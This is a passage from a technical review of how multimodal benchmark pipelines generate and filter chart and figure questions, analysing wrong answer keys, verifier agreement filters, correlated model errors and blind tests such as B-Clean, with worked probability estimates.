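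GPT-5.2 invented an answer in 96% of cases and admitted uncertainty in 8%. The two figures overlap because a model can call a label unreadable and still guess. For one chart, where the hidden label was "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that was not in the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases, and the other six models each did so in at most 19%. Gemini may also have guessed in some of the cases where it admitted uncertainty, so it could have invented answers in more than 29% of cases.

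GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact charts almost equally well, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 out of 100. A generator's skill at reading clear charts is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle an unreadable one. The form of the request also matters. When Oamen and colleagues asked for a general description of the blurred chart instead of questioning the models directly, GPT-5.2 admitted uncertainty more often (23% of the time) and Gemini less often (59%).

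Models can sometimes infer hidden text from its surroundings, but their guesses are far too unreliable for an answer key. In a second test, on 215 charts that mostly also appeared in the first, Oamen and colleagues blurred an element that a reader could infer, for example from a regular sequence of axis values. When the models gave specific answers, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. For labels that nobody could infer, the models' guesses were right only 5% to 14% of the time.

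These experiments measure how models answer questions about damaged charts, so they do not give the error rate of a generator that can choose its own questions about clear charts. They show that a capable model may fill in missing information without indicating that it was missing. Small legends and low-resolution scans could make information similarly hard to recover in a real pipeline.

Newer models still misread unaltered images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that most people find easy. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions had images. Misjudging positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon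 assigned the same cause 84% of the time.

The 73% is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues had also selected questions that earlier models sometimes failed, and only 28 of the 544 were about charts or graphs. A current model would probably write far fewer wrong keys than GPT-4V did, but we can't tell from these results how many. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 perception questions that are easy for people, likewise found consistent weaknesses in current models.

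The remaining errors would be hard to catch in an answer key. In 40% of the cases where a model failed, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so it would look plausible to anyone who did not recount. Models also tended to fail the same questions. In one group of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one.

More reasoning helps much less with perception than with calculation. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A model can correct a subtraction error by reasoning for longer, but if it has misread a bar, it will usually still get the wrong difference.

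Human volunteers did best on vision questions and models did worst on them, so human checkers are relatively strong in an area where generators are relatively weak. The volunteers and models answered different sets of questions, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### A comparison with text-only questions

A text-only benchmark shows which errors persist when a program calculates the answers. In *DRBENCHER*, Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) generated 354 questions with gpt-oss-120b, a language model from 2025. A typical question describes a mountain without naming it and asks for the air pressure at the summit. The test-taker has to identify the mountain, look up its height and calculate the pressure. The pipeline takes the height from a database and computes the answer before the language model writes the question.

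Expert annotators judged 76% of the questions valid, after one of the authors had settled their disagreements. The 86 faulty questions break down as follows:

| Error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect data | 30 |
| Ambiguous description | 24 |
| Hallucinated fact or relationship | 19 |
| Wrong entity | 9 |
| A property moved from one entity to a related one | 4 |

Most of the data errors came from company filings, whose figures change every quarter. Data errors have no direct equivalent in chart questions, where the answer key only has to match the chart. Without these errors, 84% of the questions would have been valid.

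The model also misstated facts when it turned them into questions. The database listed a chemical compound as found in an organism, but the model wrote that the organism produced it. In another case, it placed a mountain pass on the border of one range when the pass is in a neighboring range. Computing the answer in advance does not prevent these errors, because they arise when the model writes the question. Ambiguity was the second most common fault, even though the pipeline had already tried to remove ambiguous questions. The ArXivQA audit had no category for ambiguity.

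Annotators had trouble agreeing here too. They agreed on 76% of the 159 questions that two people judged independently, with an alpha of only 0.30. Most of the 38 disagreements were about hallucination and ambiguity, and only about a tenth were about outdated data, which an annotator can look up.

Part of the error rate may come from how Lee and colleagues made the benchmark difficult. They discarded questions that gpt-oss-120b solved too often, but a model's answer will rarely match a wrong answer key, so questions with wrong keys tend to remain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly but never matches a wrong key. Discarding every question whose key the model matches leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

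The same risk applies to questions that people write. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own starting questions and kept those that at least one model failed at least once. They later audited 251 groups of related questions and removed 115, for reasons including ambiguity, wrong answer keys and grading problems. They dropped a whole group if its starting question or at least two of its variants were faulty, so the share of individual questions that were faulty may have been lower than the share of groups removed.

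## Checking that the image supports the answer

A wrong answer key often comes with a fluent explanation, so most pipelines check each item with a verifier, which is either a second model or a new run of the same model. The errors a verifier can find depend on what it receives. In the earlier rainfall chart, the key might give 580 mm for Barton when the bar shows 480 mm.

One option is to show the verifier the chart, the question and the proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is right. In *ChartM³* (2025), a pipeline for chart questions, multimodal models also receive the reasoning behind the answer. They judge whether the item is relevant to the chart, has accurate data and is logically consistent. The weakness is that the verifier only has to find a proposed answer, such as 580, plausible.

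The check is stricter when the answer key is hidden from the verifier. The verifier answers the question from the chart, and a program compares its answer with the key. If the verifier reads Barton's bar as 470, a key of 580 fails the check. *CITBench* (2026), a benchmark of table-processing tasks, has six models solve each task in this way. *MMOOC* (2026) instead has three OpenAI models separately judge whether a question can be answered from its image and general knowledge, and keeps the item only if all three agree that it can.

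A key can also be compared with a second source, such as the paper's text or the chart's data, as Verma and colleagues do when they recompute numerical keys. If the rainfall report gives Barton's total as 480 mm, the comparison exposes the wrong key even if every model misreads the bar. But a key that matches the text is not necessarily grounded in the chart, because the text may contain things that the chart does not show. In *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark of chart descriptions, a model given the source paper's text often included experimental settings that nobody could infer from the chart. Three of the authors compared every claim with both the chart and the text. Selecting the charts and checking the claims took about 182 hours for 896 descriptions, or 12 minutes each.

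### LiveXiv's yes-or-no review

In LiveXiv's agreement filter, Claude Sonnet acts as the verifier and receives the image, the question, the options and GPT-4o's answer, which is the answer key. Claude is prompted to think step by step and then reply only yes or no. If it replies no, the filter removes the item. Shabtay and colleagues report that, in a preliminary manual evaluation of a subset, the filter reduced wrong answer keys by 38.5% and also removed 6.15% of the valid items.

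Suppose 200 of 1,000 items have wrong keys and 38.5% is the share of those 200 that the filter removes. The filter then removes 77 items with wrong keys and 49 valid ones, leaving about 123 wrong and 751 right keys, so the error rate falls only from 20% to about 14%. If 38.5% is instead the fall in the error rate itself, the new rate is 12.3%, and more than half of the wrong keys still remain.

Whatever the starting rate, a filter that removes a share w of the items with wrong answer keys and a share v of the valid items multiplies the odds of a wrong key by (1 − w)/(1 − v). For LiveXiv that factor is 0.615/0.9385, or about 0.66, so a collection that started with 37% wrong keys would still have about 28% after filtering.

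On this reading, Claude Sonnet approved 94% of the valid keys but also 61.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a key is right. Its score on the finished benchmark supports this. Claude Sonnet had approved every key, but when it had to choose an answer itself, it picked the key on only 75.4% of the figure questions and 83.5% of the table questions. A filter that hid the key and gave Claude Sonnet one try would have rejected about a quarter of the figure questions that passed. Some of those would have had wrong keys, and others would have been valid questions that Claude Sonnet misread. The prompts may also explain part of the gap, since the test asked for the option's letter without step-by-step thinking.

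Adding verifiers would remove more wrong keys but also more valid items. If each new verifier performed like Claude Sonnet and made its mistakes independently, it would take six to bring the error rate from 20% to just under 2%, and together they would discard 32% of the valid items. Shabtay and colleagues warn that using more models could remove the difficult questions, so they use a single verifier, about as capable as GPT-4o.

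### VeriSciQA's checks against text and figure

Li and colleagues built VeriSciQA as training data and filtered its questions using a second source and hidden answer keys. In the first check, for source consistency, DeepSeek-v3 receives a question it wrote, the options and the paragraphs that cite the figure, but not the key. It may reply that the text is not enough to determine the answer, and the question is kept only if it picks the key and nothing else. The check uses the same model and text as generation, but it still catches writing errors, such as the key that reversed the relationship between competition rate and critical mobility.

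After another check removes questions that can be answered from the caption alone, o4-mini answers each remaining question three times, using the figure, caption and answer options. The question is kept if at least two answers match the answer key.

| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 680,877 | |
| Items generated | 261,116 | 38.4% |
| After the text checks | 55,372 | 21.2% |
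| After the vote on the figure | 20,272 | 36.6% |

Running the text checks first reduces the number of expensive image requests, so o4-mini accounts for only nine of the roughly 81 model calls needed to produce each kept item.

A filter may have a low retention rate because it is thorough or because it discards many valid items. Li and colleagues found 14 valid items among 50 that the source-consistency check had rejected, and nine among 50 that o4-mini's vote had rejected. The vote rejected 35,100 items, so if the sample is typical, about 6,300 of them were valid. Even if all 20,272 kept items are valid, the vote would have discarded nearly a quarter of the valid items that reached it, about four times the share that Shabtay and colleagues report for LiveXiv. This estimate is rough, since a sample of 50 is compatible with a loss of about 3,400 to 10,800 valid items.

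Rejected items cannot show how many errors got through. The graduate students' ratings of finished items are better evidence for that:

| Average rating out of 5 | VeriSciQA | SPIQA | ArXivQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.49 | 4.19 | 3.96 |
| Match with the figure's purpose | 4.35 | 4.34 | 4.06 |
| Dependence on the figure | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
| Self-containment | 4.34 | 4.52 | 4.18 |

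These averages limit the share of ratings that could be "completely wrong", but they are not error rates. A factual-correctness rating of 1 means completely wrong and 5 means completely correct, so VeriSciQA's average of 4.49 allows at most 13% of its ratings to be 1. The corresponding limits are 20% for SPIQA and 26% for ArXivQA. Presentation may also partly explain VeriSciQA's lead, because the students rated the explanation stored with each item as well as the answer, and VeriSciQA's explanations come from a run in which o4-mini had chosen the answer marked correct.

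Li and colleagues also tested whether each stage of filtering improves the data for training. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 20,272 items from each stage and measured the change in its average across four scores on other benchmarks. Training on unfiltered items lowered the average by 0.37 points. Items that had passed the text checks raised it by 0.24, and items that had also passed the vote raised it by 2.05.

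The vote apparently makes the data more useful for training, but this is weak evidence that the answer keys are accurate. Two of the four scores come from only 250 and 122 questions, and training on the fully filtered data added just five correct answers on the first and one on the second. ArXivQA raised the average by 0.80 points despite having the lowest rating for factual correctness, while SPIQA lowered it by 0.37. The vote also selects questions that a stronger model can solve, and these might be better training data for a small model for reasons other than correct keys.

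### Do errors from text and images coincide?

Li and colleagues object to LiveXiv's method because the generator and the verifier use the same image and may hallucinate in the same way. VeriSciQA draws the question and answer key from text and uses the figure for the final check, so they argue that errors in the two steps are "less likely to coincide".

This is convincing for many errors. When DeepSeek-v3 reverses a relationship while rewording a sentence, a model looking at the curve is not especially likely to make the same mistake. Checking an answer against the figure can also reveal mistakes in the paper's own description, which a comparison with the text would miss.

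But DeepSeek-v3 and o4-mini are not fully independent. Both receive the caption, so a misleading caption can cause errors in both. They also probably have similar biases from their training data. If a chart shows accuracy falling as training data grows, DeepSeek-v3 might write that accuracy rises, as it usually does, and o4-mini might misread the curve the same way.

The options can create false agreement even when o4-mini reads the figure perfectly. GPT-4o writes the distractors on the assumption that the key is right, so if the key is wrong, the true answer may not be among the options. Suppose the options for Barton are 300, 580, 700 and 820 mm. A verifier that correctly reads 480 would probably choose 580, the nearest value, and confirm the wrong key. Allowing "none of these" as an answer would reduce this risk.

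In one published VeriSciQA item, o4-mini uses the answer options to reach its answer. The question asks when a simulation differs most from the exact solution, and the keyed answer is "near t=500". The stored explanation mentions the visible gap between the curves, but also rules out "near t=700" because the plot has no data there. Elimination like this can lead to the keyed answer without a precise reading of the figure.

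The ratings and the training experiment compare whole datasets, which differ in much more than the source of their answer keys. A direct test of the argument would give o4-mini wrong keys written from text and wrong keys written from images, then count how many of each it accepts.

### What repeated votes can and cannot remove

Let p be the probability that o4-mini picks a particular wrong key on one try. If its three tries are independent, the wrong key gets exactly two votes with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. It therefore passes with probability

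3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

A wrong key passes the vote 2.8% of the time when p = 0.1 and 21.6% of the time when p = 0.3. The vote is no better than a single try at p = 0.5 and worse above that. At p = 0.8, for example, a wrong key passes 89.6% of the time.

Voting therefore helps against occasional errors, but not against an error that the model makes every time. Suppose o4-mini picks wrong keys 20% of the time on average. If that chance is the same for every wrong key, 10.4% of them pass the vote. But if a fifth of the wrong keys match a misreading that o4-mini always makes, and it never picks the others, 20% pass, the same as with a single try, and more votes would not remove any of them. All three tries use the same model and image, so a small legend or a pair of similar colours can cause the same mistake each time.

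Occasional slips are also common. Li and colleagues later tested several models on 2,000 of the kept items. Gemini 3 Flash answered 80.5% correctly and o4-mini did worse, so o4-mini missed more than 390 items, even though it had earlier picked the keyed answer at least twice in three tries on every one. Different sampling settings may have contributed, but picking the keyed answer in two of three tries does not prove that a model reads an image consistently.

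Using models from several companies should make errors more independent, but the models may still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to the same benchmark questions. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, which is a problem for pipeline builders who want strong verifiers.

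*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about law. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A majority vote can therefore reject the correct answer when only one model chooses it.

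The two model families that LiveXiv pairs also seem to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o and Claude on 568 forecasting questions had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Some correlation is expected in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the typical correlation for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3, according to the same paper.

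None of these three studies tested figure reading, so their numbers do not apply directly to chart questions. Even so, their results suggest it is unsafe to multiply two verifiers' error rates as if the errors were independent, especially since Kelly and colleagues found that models often fail the same visual questions.

### AIBench's two-step screening

Giving the verifier more information when it fails can help avoid losing hard questions. *AIBench* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of image generators that draw a diagram of a paper's method from its text. A multimodal model answers questions about each drawing, and the share of correct answers measures how well the drawing matches the paper.

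Gemini 3 Flash writes the questions. It first turns the method text into a graph of components and the data that flows between them, then uses this graph and the paper's original figure to write questions at four levels, from single components to the purpose of the whole system. The screening has two automatic steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions from the original figure alone. If its overall accuracy for a paper is low, the pipeline drops that paper.
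2. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the questions that Gemini 3 Flash missed, together with the method text. The pipeline removes the questions that it also gets wrong.

Seven of the authors then reviewed what was left, made simple questions harder, and added new ones. This took about 20 minutes for each of the 300 papers and produced 5,704 questions.

The second step keeps a valid question that failed the first only because Gemini 3 Flash did not follow an arrow. But it also keeps a question that the text answers and the figure does not. A question can pass the first step for the wrong reason, because Gemini 3 Flash had the same figure when it wrote the answer key and may repeat its misreading.

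The results suggest that the original figures lack some of the answers in the key. When the scoring model read these figures, it correctly answered only 58.0% of the questions about connections between components, compared with 79% to 83% of the questions at the other three levels. With drawings by the image generator Nano Banana Pro, it correctly answered 74.8% of the connection questions. Liao and colleagues suggest that human authors often leave out components that readers in the field take for granted. The scoring model may also have more trouble following the arrows in hand-made figures, so a wrong answer does not always mean that information is missing.

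A question that can't be answered from the original figure is acceptable in AIBench, because the benchmark tests whether a new drawing shows what the text describes. In a test of how well models read the original figures, the same question would have an answer that the figure doesn't support. A chart benchmark could use the second step to choose questions for people to review, but not to approve questions automatically.

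### The valid questions that filters discard

An agreement filter depends only on how often the verifier picks the key. If o4-mini picks the key 30% of the time, the question has a 21.6% chance of passing its vote, whether the question is valid or its key is wrong.

If a set of 1,000 valid questions has 700 easy ones that the verifier gets right 95% of the time and 300 hard ones that it gets right 30% of the time, requiring at least two correct answers out of three keeps about 695 easy questions but only 65 hard ones. Hard questions fall from 30% of the collection to under 9%.

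The verifier will probably reject some questions that require reading a precise value between gridlines, counting many small marks, or tracing one line through several crossings. A careful person can answer these questions, and the next generation of models may be able to as well. Losing them may be tolerable for a training set, since Li and colleagues can extract more claims from more papers. In a test, they are among the most useful questions because they distinguish models that read figures better than the verifier from models that do not. AIBench's first step can remove even more questions at once, since the benchmark may lose every question about a paper if Gemini 3 Flash reads a dense figure badly.

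Changing the number of votes required doesn't solve the problem. *CITBench* keeps a task if at least three of its six models (more than a third) produce the same table. If each model independently had a 30% chance of matching the key, a hard task would pass this rule 26% of the time, compared with 2.7% if three out of three had to match. But a wrong key that each model independently reproduced 30% of the time would pass just as often under either rule.

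*CITBench* also excludes tasks that all six models solve. The paper overstates the value of agreement among models from different families by describing it as a guarantee that the keys are correct. Three models are much less likely to produce the same wrong table by chance than to pick the same wrong option out of four, but all three could misunderstand an instruction in the same way. Humans also check both the instructions and the keys.

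Disagreement is a better reason to review a question than to delete it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on existing statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly. People then compared the flagged questions with the original exam materials. They found and corrected two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other flagged questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not been given. An automatic agreement filter would have deleted the difficult questions along with the faulty ones, including the two that only needed a new key.

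## Testing whether a question can be answered without the image

Some questions, such as "What instrument measures rainfall?", can be answered without the chart. They pass every agreement filter, because a verifier that sees the chart will answer "a rain gauge" and confirm the answer key. To catch them, benchmark builders use a blind test, giving a model the question without the image and checking whether it answers correctly.

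Let p be the probability that a model picks the correct option when it sees only the question and its k options. If the text gives no help, p is 1/k. A blind test estimates p from a few tries, and a removal rule sets the highest estimate a question can have and stay in the benchmark. p is close to 1 for the rain-gauge question and about 1/4 for "Which town had the most rain?"

A question can also pass a blind test because it is faulty. The question about why the Corley station moved passes because nobody can guess the answer, and most questions with wrong answer keys will pass too. Like DRBENCHER's difficulty filter, a blind test therefore raises the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions, so builders also need to check the keys.

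### What the model sees in place of the image

The simplest blind test leaves the image out and changes nothing else. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues instead replaced the image with a white canvas in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), a study of why models fail questions about recognisable people, places and species. The canvas keeps the request in its usual form and gives the words "this image" something to refer to. But the model can detect that the canvas is blank, and may respond with that instead of an answer.

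The blind test should give the model the same text the test-taker will get. VeriSciQA supplies a caption with each question, so its blind test includes the caption and withholds only the figure. If the caption of the rainfall chart were "Corley is the wettest of four towns", the question about the wettest town would fail this test because the caption gives the answer, although it would be a good question if no caption were supplied.

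*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much richer caption to select 1,200 visual reasoning problems from existing datasets. A multimodal model is given the image and the question, and describes the visible evidence without answering. A second model then tries to answer the question five times from this description, and the filter removes the problem if at least three answers are correct.

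Answering from a description is a different test from answering without the image. A model that saw the question "Which town had the most rain?" before describing the rainfall chart would almost certainly mention that Corley has the tallest bar. The filter would then remove the question, even though nobody can answer it without the image. This suits Yan and colleagues, who want problems that are hard to put into words because they study whether models benefit from marking up an image as they reason. In a general chart benchmark, the same filter would remove many ordinary reading questions. It would also tend to keep questions for which the describing model misread the chart, since all five tries rely on the same description.

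### How many correct answers are too many

For *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three OpenAI models write multiple-choice questions about photographs, documents, product pages and robot scenes. They then had a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answer each question ten times, shuffling the options each time. They told the model in the prompt that it could not see the image and had to choose a letter. They removed a question if the share of correct answers exceeded a threshold "slightly above random chance", which depended on the number of options.

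Suppose the text of a four-option question contains no clues to the answer, and a model's ten answers without the image are independent guesses. The probability of at least j correct answers is the sum of C(10, i)(1/4)^i(3/4)^(10−i) for i from j to 10, where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the ten tries. The expected number is 2.5. A filter that discards questions with five or more correct answers would wrongly discard 7.8% of such questions. That share rises to 22.4% with a cut-off of four and 47.4% with a cut-off of three. Yes/no questions need a higher cut-off, since guessing gives six or more correct answers 37.7% of the time and eight or more 5.5%.

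As with o4-mini's repeated votes, ten runs of one model are not really independent. Shuffling the options prevents a preference for the letter B from affecting the result, but the model may also prefer an option for its content. Given 190, 290, 390 and 490 mm, for example, it may choose 290 every time, wherever it appears. In the extreme case, a model that always chose the same option for a given question would be right ten times out of ten on a quarter of the sound questions and never on the rest, so every threshold would discard the same 25%. A second model with different preferences might help to distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge.

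The result of a blind test also depends on whether the model is told to choose a letter. When Yang, Liu and colleagues gave the same Qwen model no caption and added a "cannot answer" option, it chose that option 92.6% of the time. A blind test that lets the model decline may therefore identify very few questions as answerable without the image.

Other benchmark builders test questions with several models. *DRScaffold* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had two text-only models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, answer questions about crowded indoor and street scenes. It removed a question only if both models answered correctly, and kept 80.2% of the questions. This rule rarely discards a question because of lucky guesses, but it keeps any question that only one of the models can answer from general knowledge.

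For *DatBench*, the DatologyAI Team tested 27 models with at most ten billion parameters on 33 existing datasets without the images. They removed a question if enough models answered it correctly, and set a separate threshold for each dataset. For most datasets with open-ended answers, the threshold was one model. They set higher thresholds for multiple-choice datasets, such as six for MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions.

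The table applies these rules to a sound four-option question that every model answers by independent guessing.

| Rule for removing a question | Where it comes from | Sound questions lost to luck |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two models are right | DRScaffold | 6.3% |
| At least five of ten tries are right | A possible threshold for CaptionQA | 7.8% |
| At least three of five tries are right | See2Think | 10.4% |
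| One try is right | The simplest rule | 25.0% |
| More than six of 27 models are right | DatBench, for MMMU-Pro | 52.9% |
| Any of 27 models is right | DatBench, for most open-ended questions | Over 99.9% |

The MMMU-Pro threshold would remove about half of the sound questions because six is just below the 6.75 correct answers that 27 models would average by guessing.

The DatologyAI Team report that models can answer over 70% of their "general" questions without the image. Their filter removed 72% of these questions, but 97% of the group comes from VQA-v2, an older set of questions about photographs, where the filter removed a question if just one of 27 models answered it correctly. Many VQA-v2 questions have a yes or no answer, and at least one of 27 models will almost always get such a question right. The 72% is better understood as the share of questions that at least one small model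 happened to get right.

The filter also removed 48% of the chart questions, again requiring only one correct answer to remove a question. This is compatible with the same paper's description of chart questions as having almost no blind solvability. If each model answered only 2.4% of the questions correctly without the image, and the successes were independent, at least one of the 27 would be right on 48% of them. CharXiv, one of the four chart datasets, makes correct answers without the image more likely because some of its answer keys are "Not Applicable", a natural reply from a model that has no chart. Larger models, however, have learned more facts than these 27 and might answer questions that all of them missed.

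Averaging scores over models reduces the effect of a single lucky answer. The filter in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes an item if the models' average score on it without the image is at least two thirds. This filter and a second one, which removes items that every model gets right with the image, together removed 30.0% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks.

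Vo and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed a question if any of their four models answered it correctly under any ordering of the answers. Averaging over several orders reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but under this rule each added order makes it more likely that a lucky guess will remove a question. With four models and two orders, a four-option question that does need the image would face eight independent guesses and have a 90% chance of being removed.

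A removal rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for removing questions. LiveXiv's blind test removed about 30% of the questions. If the rule removes every question that a model answers correctly in a single try with four options, only about 7% of the questions were answerable from the text, because lucky guesses would also remove a quarter of the rest. If the rule almost never removes a question because of a lucky guess, nearly all of the 30% were answerable.

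### When the prompt does not mention that the image is missing

Telling a model that it has no image may change how well it answers. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues compared two ways to run a blind test. In mirage mode, the model gets the benchmark's usual prompt, which refers to an image, without the image. In guess mode, the prompt also says that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess.

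Models in mirage mode often answer as if they could see the image. The researchers wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images and gave them to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro, asked for the number on a licence plate, answered BYR 3342, from Texas. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described such details 90% to 100% of the time.

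Four frontier models then took six image and video benchmarks in mirage mode. On average, they kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. This ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 75% with the scans and guesses at random without them would still keep about two thirds of its accuracy.

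The ratio of accuracy without images (b) to accuracy with them (s) is a fairer measure if the accuracy of guessing (g) is subtracted from both, giving (b − g)/(s − g). On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline calculated from 500 of the questions, which suggests that guessing would score about 22%. The simple ratio, b/s, is 71%, and the corrected one is 55%.

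Models also differ widely around the 70% to 80% average. In the counts Asadi and colleagues give for a later experiment, Gemini-3-Pro without images kept only 47% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, 49% on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM and 55% on MMMU-Pro. These counts also conflict with their statement that every model's score without images was higher than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

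GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three of these benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, lower in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the usual guess prompts understate how many questions a model can answer without the image. They suggest that a model in mirage mode uses hidden patterns in a benchmark that it does not use when told to guess.

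Their explanation is less certain than the drop. The guess prompt also asks GPT-5.1 to write down its reason for the answer, so the two prompts differ in more than whether they mention the missing image, and the comparison covers only one model. Still, CaptionQA's filter tells the model that it can't see the image, so it may well have missed some questions that a model can answer from the text. Running both prompts would catch more of them, but it would also give the model a second chance to guess correctly by luck.

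### How B-Clean removes questions

Benchmark builders can only run blind tests with the models available at the time. MMMU-Pro's builders had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, and MicroVQA's had used a guess prompt to look for language shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose B-Clean, which filters a benchmark again for the specific models being compared. Each candidate first answers the whole benchmark in mirage mode, without the images. B-Clean then removes every question that any candidate answered correctly, and the candidates answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step, which the researchers skipped in this experiment, trains a text-only model to find further questions to remove.

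| | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before cleaning | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after cleaning | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1, accuracy before and after | 61.5%, 15.4% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 76.0%, 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, accuracy before and after | 63.5%, 22.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, accuracy before and after | 68.8%, 23.2% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

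GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed places on two benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini went from 0.4 points ahead to 2.0 behind, a gap of ten questions. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8.0 points ahead to 1.1 behind, a gap of about five questions. Neither new order is reliable with so few questions left, although the loss of an eight-point lead is harder to attribute to chance.

#### How many questions go by luck

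If m models guess independently among k options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^m, which is 49% for three models and five options. B-Clean removes a sound question each time this happens. Asadi and colleagues list the options as A to E for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and A to D for MMMU-Pro. Ahmed and colleagues counted the options question by question, and their guessing baselines correspond to five options for MedXpertQA-MM and roughly four for MMMU-Pro, but an average of only about 4.6 for MicroVQA. With these counts, lucky guesses alone would remove 49% of sound questions from MedXpertQA-MM, 52% from MicroVQA and 58% from MMMU-Pro.

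B-Clean removed 74% to 77% of questions, so lucky guesses do not explain all the removals. But lucky guesses would remove many questions even from a perfect benchmark, and more with each candidate model added. Ten guessing models would remove 89% of sound five-option questions. Adding answer options reduces this loss. With ten options, three guessing models would remove only 27% of sound questions.

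On MicroVQA, the three models answered 456, 468 and 335 questions correctly without images. B-Clean would have removed about 45% of the benchmark if these questions had overlapped as much as possible, and 79% if each model's successes had been unrelated to the others'. It actually removed 77%, so although all three models did better than guessing, there is little sign of a common group of questions whose text gives away the answer to every model. A fourth model with a similar success rate might remove another 40% of the 240 remaining questions. The models overlapped more on the other two benchmarks, where B-Clean removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro, compared with the 82% and 85% it would have removed if their successes had been unrelated.

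#### Why the MicroVQA scores fall to chance

If the questions removed by luck were a random sample, a model that reads 60% of the images correctly should still score about 60% on the rest. On MicroVQA, however, GPT-5.1 with the images answered about 75% of the removed questions correctly and 15% of the remaining ones.

Asadi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models got part of their original scores from the text rather than the images. Other evidence supports this for MicroVQA. Ahmed and colleagues ran five other models on 500 of its questions, with and without the images. Among questions that received an answer both ways, average accuracy was 57% without the images and 60% with them.

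But B-Clean also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for its three candidate models, because it keeps only questions that all three got wrong without the image. If one of them ignores the image and repeats the answers it gave without it, it scores 0% on the cleaned test, even if it scored 45% on the full one. If it ignores the image and guesses afresh, it scores about 22%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is below the guessing rate, as one would expect if it sometimes repeated its earlier wrong answers.

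Filtering also raises the share of wrong answer keys among the remaining questions. If 50 of MicroVQA's 1,042 keys were wrong and no model ever chose them without the image, they would make up 21% of the keys for the 240 remaining questions. Gemini-3-Pro's score of 23% on this set is therefore a poor estimate of how often it can read a microscope image. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of a model that was not used in the cleaning.

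B-Clean removed about the same share of questions from MMMU-Pro as from MicroVQA, but Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on MMMU-Pro hardly changed. The share of questions removed is therefore a poor measure of how much a model's score depends on the text.

### What five models answered blind

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported a similar count for a wider range of questions. They gave five models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks without the images, and at least one model answered 2,190 of them (46%) correctly. They also calculated how the five models would score by guessing.

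| Type of question | At least one of five models right | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | No fixed rate |

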